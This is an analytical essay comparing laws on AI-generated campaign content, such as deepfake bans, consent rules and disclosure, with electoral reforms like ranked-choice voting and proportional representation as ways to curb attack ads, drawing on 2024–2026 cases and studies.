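South Korea has gone further than any American state. Since January 2024 it has banned campaigning with deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, roughly $35,000. The National Election Commission found 388 violations before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. Better detection may explain part of that increase, but the penalties clearly didn't stop people from making deepfakes.

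South Australia elects its lower house with ranked ballots and also restricts AI content. Campaigners there need a person's consent before they publish an AI-made likeness of that person in election material. Without it, they risk fines of up to A$5,000, or A$10,000 for an organisation. A consent rule applies whether a fake helps or harms a candidate. Hawaii adopted a similar law in July 2026, which bans using deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent.

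### What happened to the complaints

Most American enforcement in 2026 began with a complaint from the person or party under attack, and it was slow. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran an ad in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani walked through a park and said damaging things about themselves. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor throughout, but the ad lacked the AI disclosure that New York law requires. The state Democratic Party complained in August.

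In Wisconsin, Rebecca Cooke's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter to her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, after months of AI-made posts. A resident then complained to the state ethics commission in October, less than two weeks before the vote, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026).

The cases that reached a decision went the sponsor's way. Montana's election regulator concluded that Bartel's three mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). In Colorado, State Senator Cathy Kipp filed a complaint over an AI-made video, published by the Independence Institute, that showed her as a grocery cashier. A hearing officer dismissed it on the grounds that the video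 was parody and satire, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). News of the dismissal came three weeks after the election, so a ruling in her favour could not have changed what voters saw.

These few cases can't show how many sponsors obeyed the law without a complaint. The Wesleyan Media Project found that about 70% of AI ads carried no AI disclosure, but that figure can't show it either, because it includes ads in states without a law, ads outside the time windows and harmless uses of AI. It does show that voters can't rely on labels to tell which ads contain AI.

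### Do viewers believe a labelled fake less?

Experiments suggest that labels somewhat lower trust in both true and false content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. A label saying AI had written the headline made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false. The consultants' study of AI disclaimers found the same pattern for video ads.

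Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling written arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That makes sense, since readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. A label should matter more on a fake video, because viewers treat the video as evidence that something happened.

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether warnings stop deepfakes from influencing viewers in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments, people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were first warned that it was a deepfake. The warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Even participants who accepted that the video was fake often relied on it when judging the person's guilt. None of the people in the videos was a politician, and voters may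 resist a fake of a candidate they already like. Still, the result supports O'Connor's worry about clips that viewers know are synthetic.

A label's size also matters. Even Farid, the forensics specialist, at first missed the faint one on the Talarico video. Hawaii's large lettering would have been hard to miss, but judges are more likely to treat large labels as a burden on speech. American lawmakers may therefore have to choose between a label that viewers overlook and one that a court blocks.

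### What content rules do better than electoral rules

Content rules target fabrication directly. An electoral rule that punishes attackers discourages a forged confession and a fair complaint about taxes almost equally, except to the extent that voters notice the difference. A deepfake law can ban the forgery without restricting the complaint. If true attacks are useful to voters, as Geer argues, this is an advantage.

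These laws also apply to outside groups. Neither super PAC in the Kentucky primary would have needed second-choice votes under a ranked ballot, but Kentucky's law let Gallrein go to court over the missing notice on the battlefield video. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker against a group that spends all its money before the vote and then closes, unless the law also covers the people who run it.

The third argument is that states can act quickly. Hardly any states had election deepfake laws before 2023, and 31 had one three years later. Public Citizen, which campaigns for such laws, wants the remaining states to follow because Congress has not acted. Oklahoma's ethics commission was already considering disclosure rules in December 2026, months after fake images of two candidates spread during the Republican primary for governor, according to Focal News' *Oklahoma Ethics Commission Weighs AI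 Disclosure Rules* (2026). The state could have rules in place well before the next primary for governor.

### Attacks that content rules don't reach

Most attacks break none of these laws. Citizens for Sanity's border ad misled viewers partly by leaving out Talarico's statement that he wanted a lock on the door, and the group could have done that with a genuine clip. An attacker who fears a deepfake law can hire an actor, draw a cartoon or use a chatbot to write many unfair but arguable messages. The chatbots that shifted opinion in the British and American experiments used text, whereas most state laws concern realistic likenesses of real people.

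The satire exemption is a second way for sponsors to avoid these laws, and the Montana and Colorado cases suggest that it is broad. Regulators who read it narrowly risk punishing jokes, but a broad reading may protect any fake that includes an absurd detail. The fake of Massie checking into a hotel included the word "satirical", yet Massie thought older voters might believe it.

These laws are also hard to enforce because an investigator has to prove that a clip is artificial, often within days, and the sponsor can dispute it. Machine-readable marks would help if everyone used generators that add them, but an attacker can run an open model that doesn't, or film the screen and post the copy. The marks therefore identify AI content from people who don't mind being identified, such as a campaign that made a harmless crowd scene.

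Finally, penalties are hard to enforce against anonymous accounts and foreign intelligence services, which are also the attackers that electoral rules deter least. Meta removed the false video of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal only after it had spread. A takedown duty can work even when the author is unknown, because the platform has to act, but American courts have so far been hostile to such duties for election material.

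## How long electoral reforms and content laws last

Most American states passed election deepfake laws within about three years, and federal judges have already blocked two of them. By contrast, electoral reform is usually rare and slow, but a new rule tends to survive for decades once politicians have won seats under it. Ranked-choice voting in the United States is an exception, because opponents have been banning it almost as fast as supporters have spread it.

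### Why winners rarely change the rules

A new electoral rule normally needs the support of politicians who won under the old one. Suppose a party holds 55 of 100 seats after winning 40% of the vote under plurality. Under a proportional rule it would hold about 40 seats and need a partner to govern, so about 15 of its members would be voting to give up their seats. In Canada, Justin Trudeau promised that the 2015 election would be the last under plurality. His party then won a majority of seats with 39.5% of the vote, and he dropped the plan in 2017. A party that won partly through attacks has even less reason to adopt a rule that would reduce the benefit of attacking.

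Governments do change the rules when they expect to lose, and they often miscalculate. Salamon (2024) describes in *The Impact of Changing the House of Representatives Electoral System* how Silvio Berlusconi's majority rewrote Italy's electoral law in 2005 to keep the centre-left out of power. The centre-left won the next year by about 25,000 votes and collected the bonus seats that the new law gave the winner. In 1989, Poland's communists chose a majoritarian law that contributed to their defeat. Such surprises give cautious politicians another reason to leave the rules alone, though Italy has since replaced its law twice.

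Ferrer, in *The Effects of Proportional Representation on Election Lawmaking*, cites one count of 14 major electoral system changes in advanced democracies between 1950 and 2005. If there were 20 such countries, that would be about one major change per country every 80 years.

### New Zealand's change and the vote to keep it

According to Ferrer, New Zealand is the only established democracy to have moved from a non-proportional to a proportional system. Between 1946 and 1993, the Labour and National parties won 1,459 of the 1,470 seats filled at general elections, by Salamon's count. Yet other parties took more than 20% of the vote in 1981 and more than 30% in 1993.

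Neither large party wanted proportional representation, but both had promised a referendum while voters were angry with them. In 1992 about 85% voted for change in a non-binding referendum, and in 1993 about 54% chose the mixed-member system over plurality in a binding one.

In 2011 a National-led government asked voters whether they wanted to keep the new system, and 57.8% did. The following year the Electoral Commission recommended lowering the threshold for list seats from 5% to 4%, but the government did not act, showing the same reluctance to change the rules that had earlier kept plurality voting in place.

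Since 1956, New Zealand has also required either a supermajority in parliament or a majority in a referendum to change certain election rules, including those on the ballot paper and the voting age. A legislature could protect a content law in the same way, but courts could still strike it down in countries where they have that power.

### Ranked-choice voting in the United States

Electoral reforms are harder to keep in place in the United States. Early in the twentieth century about two dozen cities adopted the single transferable vote, and by the early 1960s all but Cambridge, Massachusetts, had abandoned it. Burlington, Vermont, repealed ranked-choice voting in 2010 after a disputed mayoral election, then brought it back for council elections in 2021.

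Three states, Alaska, Maine and Hawaii, now use ranked-choice voting for at least some statewide elections, and 19 ban it. *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting* (Skinner, 2026) lists 13 other states that allow it in some local or other elections. Five of the bans passed before 2024. Six more states banned it in 2024, six in 2025, and Indiana and Ohio in early 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026). When the bans passed, Republicans held both legislative chambers in all 19 states and the governorship in all but Kansas and Kentucky, which had Democratic governors.

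A state ban can also limit cities. Ohio's constitution lets cities choose their own voting method, so the state's new law instead cuts off local government funding to any city that adopts ranked ballots.

Opposition to ranked-choice voting extends beyond Republicans. In 2024, ranked-choice measures failed in six states, and Nevada's voters rejected a proposal they had approved two years earlier, according to *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting* from IGPA, a public affairs institute at the University of Illinois. Places that voted more heavily for Donald Trump opposed the reform more, but in most places opposition was even higher than the Trump vote would predict. In August, Griffiths's *It's Official* (2026) reported that the Democratic National Committee was about to vote on barring ranked ballots from its 2028 presidential primaries, even in states whose voters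 had approved them. A Republican elections bill in Congress also includes a ban on ranked-choice voting, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Unveils the Make Elections Great Again Act*.

Ranked choice voting has fared much better in cities. *Ranked Choice Voting Continues Momentum on Election Day 2026* (Mantell, 2026), a press release from the advocacy group FairVote, reports that its use grew from 10 cities to more than 50 cities, counties and states in a decade. In November 2026, voters in Longmont, Colorado, adopted it by 56% to 44%, while Honolulu voters rejected it. *Irvine On Track To Get New Voting Method For City Council Elections* (Hicks, 2026) reports that Irvine, California, is on course to use it for council elections from 2028.

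Courts can stop electoral reforms as well as deepfake laws. Maine's highest court blocked an attempt to expand ranked-choice voting in 2026, according to an opinion column in TheBlaze that welcomes the system's setbacks. In 2017 the same court had advised that ranked counts in general elections for governor and the legislature conflicted with the state constitution, which awards those offices to whoever has a plurality.

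### Alaska's three votes

Alaskans have voted on their system three times in six years. In 2020 they narrowly adopted a measure that combined an open primary in which the top four candidates advance, a ranked-choice general election, and a rule requiring disclosure of political contributions over $2,000. In 2024 they kept the system by only 743 votes out of more than 321,000, even though its defenders spent $14.6 million and its opponents about $500,000.

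In November 2026, Alaska voters rejected repeal of ranked-choice voting by 54% to 46% (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, FairVote). The margin was wider than in the previous repeal vote, despite a bitter dispute over the Senate ballot, where a retired teacher, Daniel J. Sullivan, had advanced alongside the incumbent, Dan S. Sullivan. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation, which found that operatives aligned with the Democratic candidate, Mary Peltola, had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator. Peltola denied knowing about it, and the teacher denied that his candidacy was illegitimate.

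Alaska's vote doesn't show how popular ranked-choice voting is by itself, because repeal would also have ended the open primary and the disclosure rule. Combining the three may have helped the reform survive, since a voter who disliked ranking could still want to know who was paying for campaigns. But it also means that one lost referendum would remove all three.

### Will the effects last once campaigns adapt?

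A rule can stay in force long after campaigns have found ways around it. In the American cities that switched to ranked ballots, the drop in negative voter-guide statements was largest at the first ranked election. Candidates may have learned afterwards that negativity hurt them less than they had feared, or the pattern may be chance. Studies of campaign tone in New Zealand don't settle whether the effect fades either, because an average over the first six proportional elections may hide a decline.

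Todd Donovan and Caroline Tolbert, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked-choice voting (RCV)*, found in early surveys that candidates in ranked-choice cities generally reported less negative campaigns, but that the most viable candidates did not. Serious contenders attract most of the attack money, so a lasting effect would need to reach them.

Candidates can adapt to ranked-choice voting by forming alliances. In Alaska's 2026 race for governor, two Republicans, Treg Taylor and Dave Bronson, told voters to rank "1-2-3, not JKT", meaning the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins. More than 67% of voters who ranked a Republican first also marked a second choice, compared with 25% of Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters. The alliance failed because Kreiss-Tomkins won 51% of first choices, so officials did not transfer any ballots.

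A party can also tell its supporters not to rank anyone else. In Australian states where voters may rank as few candidates as they like, up to 72% of Labor voters marked only one candidate when the party's campaign material recommended it, according to research by Benjamin Reilly summarised by FairVote. The rate fell sharply when the party recommended marking more. When a party advises its supporters to mark only one candidate, its rivals have fewer transfers to lose.

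Campaigns may also take several elections to shift their attacks to outside groups or anonymous accounts, so the first elections after a reform may not show its long-term effects. Candidates could also learn to cooperate over time. The New York candidates who endorsed each other in 2025 had seen earlier candidates campaign together under the same type of ballot, and may have learned from them.

### What else a new electoral rule changes

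#### Mistakes and exhausted ballots

Ranked ballots are harder to fill in. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley examined about three million ballot records for a 2025 study summarised by Ballotpedia. In a typical ranked-choice race, 4.8% of voters marked the ballot improperly, and officials were about ten times as likely to reject a vote because of a mistake as in other races. Mistakes were more common in areas with lower incomes, less education and more residents from racial minorities.

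FairVote emphasises that officials can still count most mismarked ballots, and that in the median race only 0.2% of voters invalidate their first choice by marking too many candidates. This is compatible with a tenfold difference in rates, because ten times a very small rate may still be small. Mismarked ballots matter mainly in close elections and in the communities where mistakes are concentrated.

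More ballots are lost through exhaustion, when every candidate a voter ranked has been eliminated. FairVote found that an average of about 10% of ballots were exhausted in American races that took more than one round of counting. Most of those voters had chosen to rank only a few candidates, and others had reached a limit on how many they could rank. Separate run-offs lose far more voters, as turnout typically falls by nearly 40%. FairVote also cites a study of more than 100 recent elections, which found that filling in the missing rankings would very rarely have changed the winner.

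Alaska's 2026 race for the U.S. House may have been one of those rare cases. The Republican, Nick Begich, beat an independent, Bill Hill, by 51.35% to 48.65%. When the Democrat, Eric Hafner, was eliminated, 45% of his ballots went to Hill, 6% went to Begich, and about half went to neither. If that half had split in the same proportions, Hill would have won by roughly half a point, according to a rough calculation from Huang's percentages. But voters who ranked neither finalist may not have cared which of them won.

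Researchers disagree about which voters ballot exhaustion affects most. One study listed by Ballotpedia found much higher exhaustion rates in areas with many minority voters, in New York's 2021 primary and Alaska's 2022 elections. FairVote's analysis of 2020 elections found that voters of colour tended to rank more candidates than white voters did.

#### More parties and less clear responsibility

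Proportional representation usually brings more parties into parliament. Political scientists measure this with the *effective number of parties*, which counts large parties more heavily than small ones:

N = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is one party's share of the seats. Two equal parties give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while shares of 45%, 35%, 10% and 10% give about 2.9. Ferrer calculates that New Zealand's average rose from 1.96 before the reform to 3.16 afterwards, but it had fallen back to 2.67 by the 2017 election. New Zealand's 5% threshold helps keep the number down. Poland's electoral law of 1991, by contrast, produced a highly fragmented parliament and unstable governments, according to research that Salamon cites.

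Coalitions also make it harder for voters to remove a government. After New Zealand's 2017 election, the National Party had 56 seats to Labour's 46, but New Zealand First, with 9, chose to govern with Labour. Supporters of proportional representation reply that the three parties behind the new government had together won a majority of votes, which few governments elected under plurality rules can claim. A voter who wants to punish a broken promise may still find it hard to tell which partner broke it.

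The new system also did not stop politicians from changing election law for their own benefit. Ferrer classified 58 New Zealand election laws and found that the share passed with only the government's support rose from 24% under the old system to 42% under the new one. The number of laws that made voting harder fell from five to two. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the first goes against the expectation that having more parties would force compromise. A governing party under either system could also draft content rules to suit itself.

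#### Polarisation

Many supporters hope that ranked-choice voting will elect more moderate politicians, but studies disagree on whether it does. *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* used a sample of more than 50,000 voters to estimate the results if every state adopted instant-runoff voting, the usual way of counting ranked ballots. Winners would be further from their state's typical voter than under other ways of counting ranked ballots, especially in the most polarised states. This does not mean they would be more extreme than winners under plurality.

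In Alaska, researchers who compared elections before and after the reform found more centrist winners, even though more extreme candidates had run. In Maine, the representative of the competitive House district co-sponsored more bills with the other party after the reform, while the representative of the safe district did not. Rachel Hutchinson and Benjamin Reilly, who studied Maine, caution that states with many independents and centrist voters may be more likely to adopt the reform.

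### The remedies compared

| Test | Ranked-choice voting in the U.S. | Proportional representation | Laws on AI campaign content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting it adopted | Often succeeds in cities, seldom statewide | Very rare in established democracies | 31 states, most of them in about three years |
| Repeal and court defeats | 19 states ban it; Alaska has twice refused to repeal it | New Zealand's voters kept it in 2011 | Federal courts have blocked two state laws and limited a third |
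| Effect of new technology | Ballots work as before, but hidden sponsors avoid backlash | Same, and coalition partners may not learn who attacked them | Legal definitions can become outdated |
| Attackers it reaches best | Candidates who need transfers | Parties that need partners | Sponsors who can be identified, including outside groups |
| Attackers it misses | Strong front-runners, outside groups, anonymous and foreign accounts | Parties that nobody will govern with, anonymous and foreign accounts | Anonymous and foreign accounts, satirists, users of genuine but misleading clips |
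| Other effects | More ballot errors and exhausted ballots, more freedom to back minor candidates | More parties, coalition governments, fairer seat shares | Some lawful satire goes unpublished |

A content law that covers fabricated videos may miss whatever replaces them a year later. An electoral rule doesn't define any technology, so it can't become outdated in that way. But legislators can repair a content law more quickly than they can change an electoral system. Hawaii, for example, adopted its consent rule about six months after a judge struck down its earlier deepfake law.

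### Should anyone change the electoral rule to reduce attacks?

The effect on attack ads alone is not a good enough reason to adopt an electoral rule, because the rule affects who governs, and therefore taxes, schools and foreign policy, for decades. The evidence that it makes campaigns more civil is limited and doesn't cover AI-made attacks. Electoral rules also have the least effect on anonymous attackers, who gain most from AI. A disclosure law would be cheaper, and easier to undo if it failed.

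Supporters of reform can reply that keeping plurality is also a choice with side effects, and that a small effect may matter more if it lasts. A rule that prevented 5% of attacks in each of ten elections would prevent the equivalent of half of one election's attacks, more than a law that prevented 30% in one election before a court struck it down. This assumes a steady effect, which the evidence from American cities gives some reason to doubt. The reply is persuasive for a city or country that is already considering reform for other reasons, such as fairer representation, because a possible reduction in attacks can then count as a modest extra benefit.

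### Combining the two remedies

Rules that identify sponsors and rules that make candidates need their rivals' supporters could strengthen each other. In the race between A, B and C, A had 34% of first choices, B 39% and C 27% after an outside group attacked A on B's behalf. Suppose 60% of C's supporters prefer B to A if they don't connect B with the attack, but only 30% do once they know who was behind it.

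| Share of C's supporters who learn of the connection | Plurality | Ranked choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | B wins, 39 to 34 | B wins, 55.2 to 44.8 |
| Half | B wins, 39 to 34 | B wins, 51.2 to 48.9 |
| All | B wins, 39 to 34 | A wins, 52.9 to 47.1 |

Under plurality, what C's supporters learn hurts B only if they abandon C for A, but under ranked-choice voting, B loses once about 64% of them know. Disclosure would have to reach most of C's supporters before they vote, so a report filed after the election, like the one from the super PAC behind the fake Gallrein video in Kentucky, would come too late.

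Alaska combines ranked ballots with donor disclosure, but no study has tested whether the combination deters attacks. Disclosure rules are more likely than a deepfake ban to survive a court challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend freely on elections but upheld disclosure requirements for political ads by eight votes to one.

Ranked ballots also need a safeguard against attacks forged in a rival's name. Federal law already bars candidates from impersonating their opponents, and reformers could extend that ban to other sponsors and assign enforcement to a body that can rule within days. Because the ban would concern who made a message rather than what it claims about a candidate, it might avoid some of the objections that judges raised to broader deepfake laws.

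Proportional systems would benefit from a rule requiring politicians to declare the political pages they run, including unpaid ones. The European rules on paid advertising would not have revealed who ran the Dutch page of fake Timmermans images. A declaration rule would have told voters and party leaders much earlier, provided the two members who ran the page had obeyed it. Even then, the PVV could not have lost coalition partners over the page, because it had none left.
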